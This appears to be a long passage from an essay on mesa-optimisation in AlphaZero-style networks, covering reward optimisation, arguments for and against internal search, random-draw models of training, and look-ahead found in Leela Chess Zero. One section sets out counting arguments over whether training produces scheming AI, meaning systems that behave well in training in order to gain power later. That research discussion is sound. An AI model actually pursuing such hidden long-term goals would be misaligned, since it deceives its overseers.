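Turner is right that selecting a system for X doesn't logically imply that the system pursues X, but it doesn't rule that out either, and AlphaZero differs from the cases in the essay. In REINFORCE, the result of a game only scales the update to the weights, and the finished network need not contain any estimate of the result. In AlphaZero, training explicitly fits one output of the network to the expected result, and the programmers wrote a search that maximises this output. Evolution had no comparable way to build a prediction of genetic fitness into the brain and connect it to a planner.

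The prediction might still rest on a proxy. Suppose the player who captures more stones nearly always wins in early self-play games. The network could then get a low loss by counting captures, and the search would favour moves that capture stones. But such a search would soon steer games into positions where one side has captured more and is losing anyway. The results of those games would enter the training data, and relying on captures would then raise the network's loss. Training on new games is thus a second way for the system to correct its evaluator, besides running more simulations, and gwern's argument relies on both. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and only the search can correct a mistake that survived self-play, for the position on the board and with the simulations available.

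gwern also offers evidence from play. Go programs based on tree search were known for giving away points when they were ahead, in order to make the win safer, and for taking large risks when behind. They evidently pursued the win and not the margin. This counts against simple proxies such as territory or captured stones. It doesn't show that the search was what kept the program aimed at winning, at least in AlphaZero, because an evaluator trained only on wins and losses would favour the same safe moves. In older programs, which played random games to the end from each leaf, the search did work with actual results. By Turner's own criterion, those programs optimised their reward.

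Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. By "reward" gwern means the result of the game under its rules. Turner means the signal that the training algorithm receives, and lists winning among the things that merely accompany it. No move in Go obtains that signal without winning, so playing Go can't test whether AlphaZero is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Both could agree that AlphaZero plays to win and doesn't try to increase a number stored on a computer.

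The factual disagreement is about how far the search corrects the network's evaluations with the number of simulations that programs actually use. Suppose the scoring rule inside a fully trained chess AlphaZero's search were reversed, so that delivering checkmate counted as a loss, but the network were left unchanged. With unlimited simulations, the program would try to get itself checkmated from the first move, as gwern's account implies. With 800, nearly all the leaf values in the opening and middlegame would still come from a network that predicts ordinary wins, so the program would build up a winning attack and then steer away from each checkmate as it came within reach of the search. MuZero, given the same change, would deliver the checkmate however long it searched, because its search never uses the true result.

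## Arguments for and against search arising inside the network

No programmer wrote a search into AlphaZero's raw network, so if it contains one, training produced it. The training loop is an optimiser, but that doesn't settle whether the network is one. If a programmer kept the loop but replaced the network with an enormous table holding a separate entry for every position, the loop would still optimise, but the table would only look up answers. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a table can never be a mesa-optimiser. If the programmer instead used TreeQN, an architecture with a small tree search built into its layers, the trained network would be an optimiser by design. Evolution likewise produced both plants, which mostly follow fixed responses, and animals that plan.

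The self-play loop therefore neither guarantees an optimiser nor rules one out. The important question is whether the games, training targets and kind of network used here make an optimiser more or less likely.

### Search as a short description of a long policy

The best-known argument for internal search is that search can compactly encode a very complicated policy, such as the one good chess requires. A search needs the rules, a way to score positions and a procedure for trying moves, but not the right move for every position. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour simple learned algorithms like this over complex ones.

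For a long maze, a list of every turn on the route takes up more space than a general path-finding program. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore find one that solves all mazes, even if it had trained on only a single maze. The argument doesn't apply to tasks like tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so a search would save no space.

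Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, proved that rules can be far more compact than values. In their simplest example, a position is a row of n bits, each move flips two of them, and the goal is to make every bit zero. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers can compute the result of any move while staying small, but such a circuit must grow exponentially with n to compute which positions are winnable.

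This supports the compression argument, because the rules take much less space to store than the values. But the theorem also covers circuits that search, so an internal search would be no smaller at that depth. The example also has a shortcut. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so a position is winnable exactly when that number is even. Counting the ones is much easier than trying sequences of flips, and neural networks can do it in a few layers because their units can add many inputs at once.

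Zhu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five simulated robot tasks. The networks approximated the optimal action values much less accurately than they did the physics or the rewards, although the "optimal" values were estimates from a trained agent.

### General-purpose search

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth extended the compression argument in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). A general-purpose search, as he defines it, takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. It needn't generate complete plans and test them one by one, which would be far too slow for most problems.

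Efficient searches use heuristics, which are usually specialised. Wentworth replies that general methods can produce them. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem and use its solution as a guide. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and we can use the straight-line distance to the exit to choose which passages to try first. A system could store this one method instead of a separate heuristic for every problem.

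The argument also relies on search being recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may pass through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind. A search that accepts any start and any goal can call itself on these subproblems, so a single compact routine can handle many of them.

Board games are recursive in an especially simple way, because evaluating the position after a move is the same task as evaluating the position before it, with the players' roles reversed. The case for a search that accepts any goal is weaker in board games, because AlphaZero always plays to win and only subgoals, such as trapping a queen, vary.

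### Varied situations

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied tasks favour search, and they give a simple model. Let P be the total amount of optimisation done by training, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can use f(x) of these bits to build an internal search that contributes x bits in every situation it meets. It spreads the rest over N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The total for each situation is

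(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For illustration, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Situations N | Total per situation without search | Best total with search | Bits from search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

With ten situations, a search is hardly worth building. With a thousand, it provides everything, because direct tuning is spread too thinly.

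The argument's weak point is its assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this part of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, one reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 handled many different tasks with a single policy. Chess positions also share many features. A network that learns not to leave its queen undefended can apply this in millions of positions, so the effective N is much smaller than the number of positions.

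Another reader proposed a game with no such regularities. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn the computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that changes unpredictably whenever the input changes. After ten turns, the first player wins if the code begins with a 1. Heuristics seem useless here. A network could memorise all 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, but not if each game started from a random string.

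Even then, a network of fixed depth might be unable to search. Each SHA-256 hash takes 64 sequential rounds, so with one hash per turn, following a single line for ten turns takes 640 rounds. A typical game-playing network has far fewer layers than that. A game can therefore require search that such a network cannot learn to do. Chess is more regular, and following a single line takes much less computation, so a network could benefit from both heuristics and a little search.

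### Learning to imitate a search

The training targets are an additional reason why a search might develop inside AlphaZero's network, since they come from the tree search's choices. Suppose that in one position the tree search finds a winning queen sacrifice and gives it 90% of the visits. If the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 2%, that move adds 0.9 × −log 0.02 ≈ 3.5 to the loss. At 60%, it would add only about 0.46. Any internal computation that picks out such sacrifices therefore greatly reduces the loss in these positions. If they make up 1% of the training data, though, the average reduction is only about 0.03, and using the same layers to improve predictions for ordinary moves might reduce the loss more.

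The target also changes as the network learns. Once the network predicts short tactics, the tree search can spend more of its simulations on longer ones, which then enter the next round of training data. Look-ahead would also help the value output, because it has to predict the results of games in which both sides search.

Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that because humans often optimise, a system that learns to predict them may develop machinery for reasoning about optimisation and then reuse it to optimise. A reader of the online version objected that a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesise, but thought the distinction was less clear for arithmetic. Tree search is closer to arithmetic, because predicting its output perfectly is the same as computing it. But the network only has to approximate that output, and it may do so by a method quite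 different from tree search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay on what internal search would look like in practice, compares the network to a chess grandmaster with one second per move. The grandmaster works through hardly any variations in that second, but relies on intuitions from years of working through them to choose a move that approximates what a search would find.

### A fixed budget of computation

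Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, rejects the compression argument, arguing that gradient descent doesn't select for short programs. Programmers look for short programs to save their own time, and short programs often use search. An extreme example is bogosort, probably the shortest sorting program, which is very slow because it shuffles a list at random until the list happens to be in order.

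The network's architecture fixes the number of layers, the calculations in each and the memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to give the best answers within these limits. A search inside the network would use computation and memory that could have supported better heuristics. It would also make the program shorter, but training does little to favour short programs. AlphaZero's loss penalises large weights, which is not the same as penalising long programs.

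A search may not be compact in a standard feed-forward network. An ordinary program can store a procedure once and repeat it in a loop, but each layer of the network has its own weights, so a procedure that runs five times in sequence needs roughly five copies. Convolutional layers reuse the same weights on every part of the board, so one copy of a rule covers the whole board, but applying the rule several times in a row still takes several copies. A recurrent network avoids this duplication by applying the same layers repeatedly.

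In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Vendrov partly conceded the point. Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect searches that rely on good heuristics, even though these searches need extra resources. Vendrov also accepted the argument from recursion, but only for recurrent networks, and still rejected the compression argument.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on program length to favour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them, since more of the optimisation would then be done during training. AlphaZero's network has a cap on running time rather than a penalty. A pass takes the same time whether or not it contains a search, so the only disadvantage of a search that fits under the cap is that it displaces heuristics.

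The size of that disadvantage depends on the game. Vendrov accepts that training may well produce search in randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to use, but thinks that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, plays extremely well without comparing many possibilities. Vendrov is less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, and expects no search in it, but thinks that imitating a search might lead it to make similar mistakes in new situations.

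### What fits into fifteen layers

Millidge objects more specifically that direct optimisation usually requires many repeated steps, whereas one pass through a network has a fixed length and no natural way to branch. A search could extend over several passes if each one passed information to the next, as happens when a language model reads its own earlier output. AlphaZero's network has essentially no way to do this, because each call receives only a board position and its recent history. MuZero's network is a partial exception, since its learned model passes an internal state from one call to the next.

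We can roughly estimate how tight the limit is. If each chess position has 30 legal moves, a search three plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) covers 30³ = 27,000 lines and 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930 future positions. By comparison, a 15-layer transformer might carry 1,000 numbers per square from one layer to the next, or 64,000 in total. In this kind of network, every square can draw on information from every other square at each layer.

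The network can't work through the lines one after another, because each layer would have to process 1,800 of them. If it represented all the positions at once, it would have about 2.3 numbers for each and no room for anything else. Alpha-beta search can skip lines that can't affect the result, but even with perfect move ordering it has to examine 929 lines.

Following a few lines is much more feasible. If early layers narrow the choice to three candidate moves at each ply, the network has to follow only 27 lines, containing 39 positions. It could use about 1,600 numbers to represent each position, or 26 per square. If playing a move on an internal board and finding the likely replies takes four layers, three plies take twelve, which leaves three layers to compare the results. The four layers are a guess, and heuristics would need some of the same space. Still, the comparison rules out an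 exhaustive three-ply search but not a selective one.

A network might also process many lines of play together. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied finding a path between two points in a graph. They proved that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check before each step whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 4,097 steps for 15 layers. Each additional layer roughly doubles the distance because it can combine shorter-range records. For example, combining records of what lies within two steps of each point gives what lies within four.

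Depth alone is therefore a weaker obstacle than it seems, but chess is harder in several ways. Ma and Sojoudi's network receives the whole graph as input, whereas a chess network receives one position and has to work out the others. Their network's width also grows in proportion to the number of points in the graph, and the three-ply tree would have about 28,000. The graph has no opponent, but in chess a path to checkmate is useless if the other player can leave it. The result also shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof that gradient descent can find such weights covers only a two-layer version without the long look-ahead, in which Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer by hand.

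### The planner outside the network

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coded optimisation, such as Monte Carlo tree search, might reduce the benefit of mesa-optimisers by doing some of the optimisation they would otherwise do. They also suggest that a network trained to play chess well without a planner would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Together, these suggestions imply that AlphaZero's network, which is paired with a planner, would do less internal search than an equally strong network that plays without one.

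The argument that a built-in planner removes the incentive for the network to learn search is strong when training scores their combined output. If the planner finds a tactic, the output is already right and the network gains nothing by finding it too. But AlphaZero's policy loss compares the network's single-pass output with the result of a finished search, so the planner supplies examples from which the network could learn to look ahead. A later search cannot reduce this loss. If internal look-ahead makes the network's prediction more accurate, gradient descent will strengthen it, even though the tree search would have found the same move.

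Pairing the network with a planner gives developers reason to make the network smaller, which leaves less room for internal search. The full player calls its network hundreds of times per move, so the network must be fast, and developers can accept one that misses tactics the search will find.

The training targets also suit a player that searches. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, trains its policy to match the search's visit distributions, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that this suits playing without search poorly. One likely reason is that a good move's prior only has to be high enough for the tree search to try it, while a network playing without search has to rank the move first.

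### What each view predicts

The two sides make different predictions about how the network works internally and how it plays in unfamiliar positions. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* defends an intermediate view, in which a network combines many heuristics with fragments of search.

| View | Inside the network | In unfamiliar positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal search | Several possible continuations, which later layers evaluate and compare | Good play if the solution is short, with failures when a line is too long or the network misjudges its final position |
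| Learned heuristics | Features of the current board that lead directly to a move | Worse play the less a position resembles the training data, even if the solution is short |
| A mixture | Look-ahead for some kinds of moves, among many heuristics | Some short tactics found and others missed, with no clear limit on depth |

Suppose an attacking sacrifice normally wins, but in one position a displaced pawn gives the opponent a defence two plies later. A network that relies on the pattern will tend to play the sacrifice, while one that searches the line will reject it. A position with five knights and a forced win in three plies tests the reverse case, where few of the usual patterns apply but a short search would find the win.

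Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ more as computation increases. A raw network can't use more time on a difficult position, so any such difference would have to appear within a single pass.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also predicts that networks won't solve problems by repeating the same step. Its test case is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. It predicts that a trained network will use heuristics rather than the textbook algorithm, though one reader expected the algorithm to appear if the network had enough layers for the size of the problem. The essay also predicts that a general-purpose language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though the same tree search could play both.

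Sources also disagree about how a network's size affects internal search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that search will gradually become stronger in more powerful models. In the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one participant suspected that if a network did run something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way would not, because it would have room for enough heuristics. One of the paper's co-authors suspected that AlphaZero's policy network does some search and would have to do more to match the full AlphaZero player.

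A network's play alone may not be enough to decide between these views. Another participant pointed out that search copes with new situations only if it correctly identifies the available moves, their consequences and how good those consequences are. A network whose internal search uses a poor evaluation could therefore fail in the same positions as one that relies on patterns. Evidence from inside the network is also hard to interpret because, as *Searching for Search* (2022) points out, nobody has a good picture of the algorithms that networks are likely to learn. Failing to find a recognisable tree is thus only weak evidence against internal search. Finding that the network's choice depends on its representation of a particular later move would be much stronger evidence of look-ahead, but would not by itself show that the network compares alternatives.

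## The trained network as a random draw from the programs that fit its training

Many settings of AlphaGo Zero's weights would match its training targets about equally well, some perhaps by searching internally and others by recognising patterns, so something other than the targets must determine which one training produces. One proposal is that the result is close to a random draw from the networks that fit. Such a draw could be made by setting all the weights at random, discarding the network if it fails to match the targets, and repeating until one matches. If the proposal is right, gradient descent produces each kind of network about as often as this procedure would.

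Researchers call the procedure "guess and check". It would take far too long for any useful network, and gradient descent instead improves one network step by step. The proposal is only that the two procedures give similar results.

### From random weights to a posterior

For a network with a fixed architecture, the initial weights are drawn at random, usually from an independent Gaussian for each weight. Every setting of the weights computes some function f from inputs to outputs. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f. Statisticians call P a prior. It is a distribution over the functions the whole network can compute, unlike the move priors in a tree search, which are distributions over moves.

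Now discard every network that fails to match the training targets S. Among those that remain, the probability of f is

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f matches S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that match. This is Bayes' rule, and P(f|S) is the posterior. The targets only eliminate functions. If two functions both match, their relative probabilities are the same as before training.

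Suppose 1,000 of a trillion random networks match the targets, and 900 of them compute the same function f, 90 compute g, and the other ten each compute a different function. The posterior probability of f is then 0.9, although f is only one of twelve functions that fit. The procedure draws weights at random, so it is more likely to produce a function that many weight settings compute.

Simple functions tend to have this advantage. As an analogy, take programs written as strings of 100 bits. If a program does all its work in the first 20 bits and ignores the rest, 2⁸⁰ strings behave identically, which is a share of 2⁻²⁰. A program that needs 30 bits has a share of 2⁻³⁰, about a thousandth as large. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite a similar limit for neural networks,

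P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. The limit makes complex functions rare, but it doesn't guarantee that simple ones are common. Some deep networks with large initial weights have almost no bias towards simplicity.

The strength of the bias matters too, because the number of functions with K-bit descriptions grows as about 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, report that in ordinary networks the bias exactly offsets this growth. Each level of complexity then gets about the same total probability, so the data can determine which level is favoured.

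AlphaGo Zero needs a softer version of the posterior, because no network can match noisy game results exactly. Instead of discarding networks, we can weight each one by exp(−nℓ), where n is the number of training examples and ℓ is the network's average loss. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to compare two regions of similar networks under this rule. For large n, the region with the lower value of

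nℓ + λ log n

has the higher posterior probability. Here λ measures complexity and is lower for simpler solutions.

For example, suppose that looking ahead lowers a chess network's average loss by 0.03 but raises λ by 1,000. The network that looks ahead becomes more probable under the posterior than the simpler one without look-ahead once there are more than about 430,000 independent examples, because the benefit grows in proportion to n and the penalty only with log n. The figure for λ is invented, and positions from the same game aren't independent. Still, AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games, so a random draw could easily include a complicated ability if it improved the predictions.

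### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues tested how closely training resembles random sampling. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd, and tested it on 100 images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both networks gave the same answers on all 100 test images. This leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training images perfectly.

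They trained a million networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Each run started from new random weights and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. Guess and check was infeasible, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks exactly if their layers are infinitely wide, and drew a million samples from that model too.

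The two methods found largely the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Their frequencies under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, and a few dozen functions made up 90% of each method's results. If all the functions that fit had been equally likely, we would not expect any function to appear twice. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

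Mingard and colleagues found similar results on images of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements, and with several variants of SGD. They concluded that the architecture mostly determines which of the functions that fit the training data the network learns. The optimiser has smaller effects. With one variant, for instance, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

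Randomising 20% of the training labels made the agreement much worse. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the random samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs, and the error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for sampling. AlphaGo Zero's value targets are noisy too, so its value output may be further from a random draw than its policy output. The comparison is loose, though, because AlphaGo Zero's network doesn't have to fit every result exactly.

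Mingard and colleagues also tested small networks on tasks with two possible answers and compared only the networks' answers. Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways, so the experiment can't show whether training and sampling would be equally likely to produce an internal search.

### Tests with real random networks

The Gaussian process is only an approximation, and experiments that sampled actual networks have given mixed results. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random and SGD-trained networks that fitted a few training examples perfectly. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but not the random ones, so Peleg and Hein attributed that benefit to SGD. Extra depth harmed both about equally, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm.

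Their training sets had at most 32 examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that this was why the results differed from those of studies with more data. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this, they used a random walk through the settings that increasingly avoids combinations it has already visited. How strongly it has to avoid a combination indicates how common it is.

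The table shows test accuracy on the smallest of the three architectures, both for the most common kind of network that fits all the training images and for networks trained by gradient descent.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: trained | Clothing: random | Clothing: trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
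| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training shrank from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. There were exceptions, such as a deeper network on digits, where the gap grew from 8.3 points to 12.6 between 300 and 600 images. If the overall trend continued to millions of examples, random sampling would be a good model of trained networks' accuracy on new data. That is a long extrapolation, and the longest of these runs took 645 hours for 600 images. Even equal accuracy wouldn't mean that the two methods find the same functions.

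Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) describes it as "increasingly evident" that SGD behaves like uniform sampling from the networks that fit the data. Given the experiments above, that claim is too strong as a general statement.

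Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior. They find a weaker version of the proposal more plausible, in which training reaches each broad region of good networks about as often as the region's size would suggest, even if it favours some points within the region. Consistent with this, they estimated that a network deliberately trained to generalise badly occupied a smaller region than a normal one, although both fitted the training data.

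### Counting arguments

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI rely on a similar picture. Many goals would lead a system to behave well in training, and most of them are not what its developers intended, so training will probably produce a system with an unintended goal. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, developed a version of this argument in a report on "scheming", where a system behaves well in training only to gain power later. In his version, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well.

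Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Many more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, so by the same reasoning, trained networks should nearly always memorise, but they do generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on just 992 problems. A function that fits those can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so almost every such function is useless.

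The same parody applies to Go. With 200 legal moves per position, there are about 10²³⁰¹ ways to choose one move in each of 1,000 positions that weren't in the training data. Nearly all of these combinations are terrible, but a trained network usually plays sensible moves in new positions.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The parody is a good objection to treating all functions as equally likely, but it doesn't refute the random-draw model, which gives functions very unequal probabilities.

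Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, similarly replied that counting arguments should count programs, including all the ways of filling in the bits a program doesn't use. A short program that generalises then outweighs long ones that memorise. But Hubinger thinks counting this way can still favour deception. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify, while having some long-term goal takes 15 bits and specifying which one takes another 10. Any particular deceptive goal then has a share of 2⁻²⁵, which makes it 32 times less likely than the intended goal at 2⁻²⁰. But there are 1,024 deceptive goals, with a combined share of 2⁻¹⁵, so deception as a whole is 32 times more likely than the intended goal.

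These numbers are only an illustration, and the result reverses if having any long-term goal takes more bits than the intended goal. In the discussion below the essay, one of its authors asked why reasoning about idealised computer programs should apply to neural networks. Hubinger called this reasoning a reasonable first approximation, because networks don't generally memorise.

Carlsmith defended a more modest form of counting, for cases where we know little about what training favours. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he recently chose golf, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about which restaurant he chose. Similarly, the fact that networks don't memorise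 shows that training favours some programs over others, but not whether it favours schemers. Carlsmith accepted that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any such count.

Participants in a later online exchange disagreed about how much can be concluded from counting. One gave the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Counting works in a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of winning, but the functions a network might learn aren't equally likely. Another participant replied that any such argument needs some weighting, and that unintended goals are still more likely under every reasonable one.

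The same exchange drew on an experiment in which an agent was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. A preference for simple rules would predict both results. Going right was a simple rule too, so such a preference doesn't ensure that a network learns what its developers wanted.

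### How self-play changes the model

AlphaGo Zero's network could be a random draw from the programs that fit its training and still be the product of a highly directed process. Similarly, a company might set a very hard exam and hire at random from the people who pass. Everyone it hires will be able to do what the exam requires, but their other traits will be left to chance.

Random weights have a negligible chance of playing Go well. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of one in 10^360,000,000 that random weights would behave almost exactly like one small trained language model. The estimate may be far too low, and it covers only one model, whereas many others would be equally good. But the posterior divides by P(S), the probability of matching the targets, so it doesn't matter how small P(S) is.

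AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop produced its targets over many rounds of search and training. If the random-draw model is right, the final network is a typical one among those that match these targets, so the directedness of the loop gives no additional reason to expect an optimiser inside the network. If matching the targets in a single pass requires internal search, every network in the draw will have it. Otherwise, the chance of an internal search is the share of matching weight settings that implement one. If search needed only ten fewer bits than heuristics, as the compression argument might suggest, it would be about 1,000 times as likely.

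*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes regularisation, which sacrifices some fit to the data, from the inductive bias that selects among models that fit equally well. DeepMind deliberately regularised AlphaGo Zero with a penalty on large weights, but nobody designed the inductive bias that selects among the networks still tied under that penalty.

The posterior is defined for fixed targets, but in self-play the targets depend on earlier networks. If every round began with fresh random weights, earlier networks would affect the last one only through the final set of targets. AlphaGo Zero instead keeps training the same weights, so features learned in the first hours may affect what it learns later.

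In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger called training "path dependent" if runs of the same process can produce very different networks. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in general, partly because of the results of Mingard and colleagues, but described reinforcement learning as especially path dependent, since the same set-up sometimes learns a task and sometimes fails completely. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from image classification to self-play.

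Self-play can also preserve accidental preferences through its training targets. If two moves are equally good and the search values them equally, the regularised solution is the network's own prior, so a 70–30 preference for one move produces a target of about 70–30. The noise that AlphaGo Zero adds at the root pulls this back to about 65–35 on average, but small value errors can strengthen the preference. With 800 simulations and c = 1.25, overvaluing one of two equal moves by 0.01 turns an even choice into about 56–44. Without the noise, that preference would grow in later rounds if the error persisted.

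When one move is clearly better, the search shifts probability towards it, however the network rated it before, as long as the search tries the move and values it correctly. The training targets depend on earlier rounds, so no single posterior covers the whole training run, but the final network may still be fairly typical of the networks that fit the targets its own training history produced.

### Comparing separate training runs

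If this weaker claim is right, networks from independent runs should usually agree in familiar positions where one move is clearly best. They should differ more often when choosing between equally good moves, and in unusual positions that the training games didn't cover. Agreement in unusual positions would mean that the architecture and the shared training method favour one way of generalising.

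One way to measure agreement between training runs is to find the share p(a) of runs that prefer each move a in a given position. The chance that two randomly chosen runs agree is then Σ p(a)². If 90% of runs prefer one move and 10% prefer another, that chance is 82%.

Three sets of networks would help to separate the possible causes of disagreement:

- Networks that start from fresh random weights and train on the same saved self-play games would differ only because of the draw.
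- Networks that train on those same games, but start from weights saved early in different runs, would also show the effect of inherited weights.
- Networks from entirely separate self-play runs would add the effect of different training games.

If the first set disagreed nearly as much as the third, the history of each run would matter little. If only the third disagreed widely, the random-draw model would leave out most of what determines the final network.

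Repeated self-play runs, such as those of Anthony and colleagues in Hex and Oren and colleagues in Go, provide some evidence, but mainly about playing strength, and equally strong players can choose different moves. Some attacks on one Go program also work on others, which suggests that separately trained networks share some weaknesses. Completely arbitrary behaviour outside the training positions wouldn't explain this.

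Hubinger's talk describes a closer comparison, an experiment in which researchers trained several copies of the language model BERT on exactly the same data. Some copies generalised to new tasks in almost the same way, while others generalised completely differently. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and the data was fixed, so the training data left important behaviour undetermined even without the feedback of self-play.

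## Look-ahead found inside chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have examined the internals of two kinds of game-playing network and found that both look ahead, meaning that future moves help determine the present one. The first is the network inside Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by imitating a tree search. The second plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and learned from rewards alone, with no search in its training. The Sokoban networks nevertheless come closer than the chess network to running a recognisable search.

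### A future move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network by itself, choosing each move in one pass. This version had learned from the search results of an earlier Leela network. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates every list at every layer. Its final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares they involve.

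In one puzzle, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with the follow-up move, rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information stored on h4 should affect its choice, even though the knight doesn't land there.

Most chess positions require little look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected hard ones. They started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move. They dropped a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if the full network gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required the small network to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that the line was nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

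They then used *activation patching*. For each puzzle, a program adds or removes a pawn or moves one piece so that the winning move no longer works. It picks a change that alters the full network's answer but barely affects the small network's, on the theory that a simple rule of thumb would overlook it. The full network then processes the original board, but at one layer the program replaces the numbers for one square with those from the altered board. If the winning move's probability drops, the original numbers for that square held information the network needed.

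Jenner and colleagues measured the drop in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the follow-up's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they excluded the altered square and the first move's landing square, and took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. This effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

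In the early layers, the important square was the altered one; in the middle layers, it was the square where the follow-up move lands; and in the late layers, it was the square where the first move lands.

### From the follow-up back to the first move

Leela moves information between squares through *attention heads*, with 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much of one square's content it passes to the other. Each head therefore computes 4,096 weights, and the whole network computes about 1.5 million.

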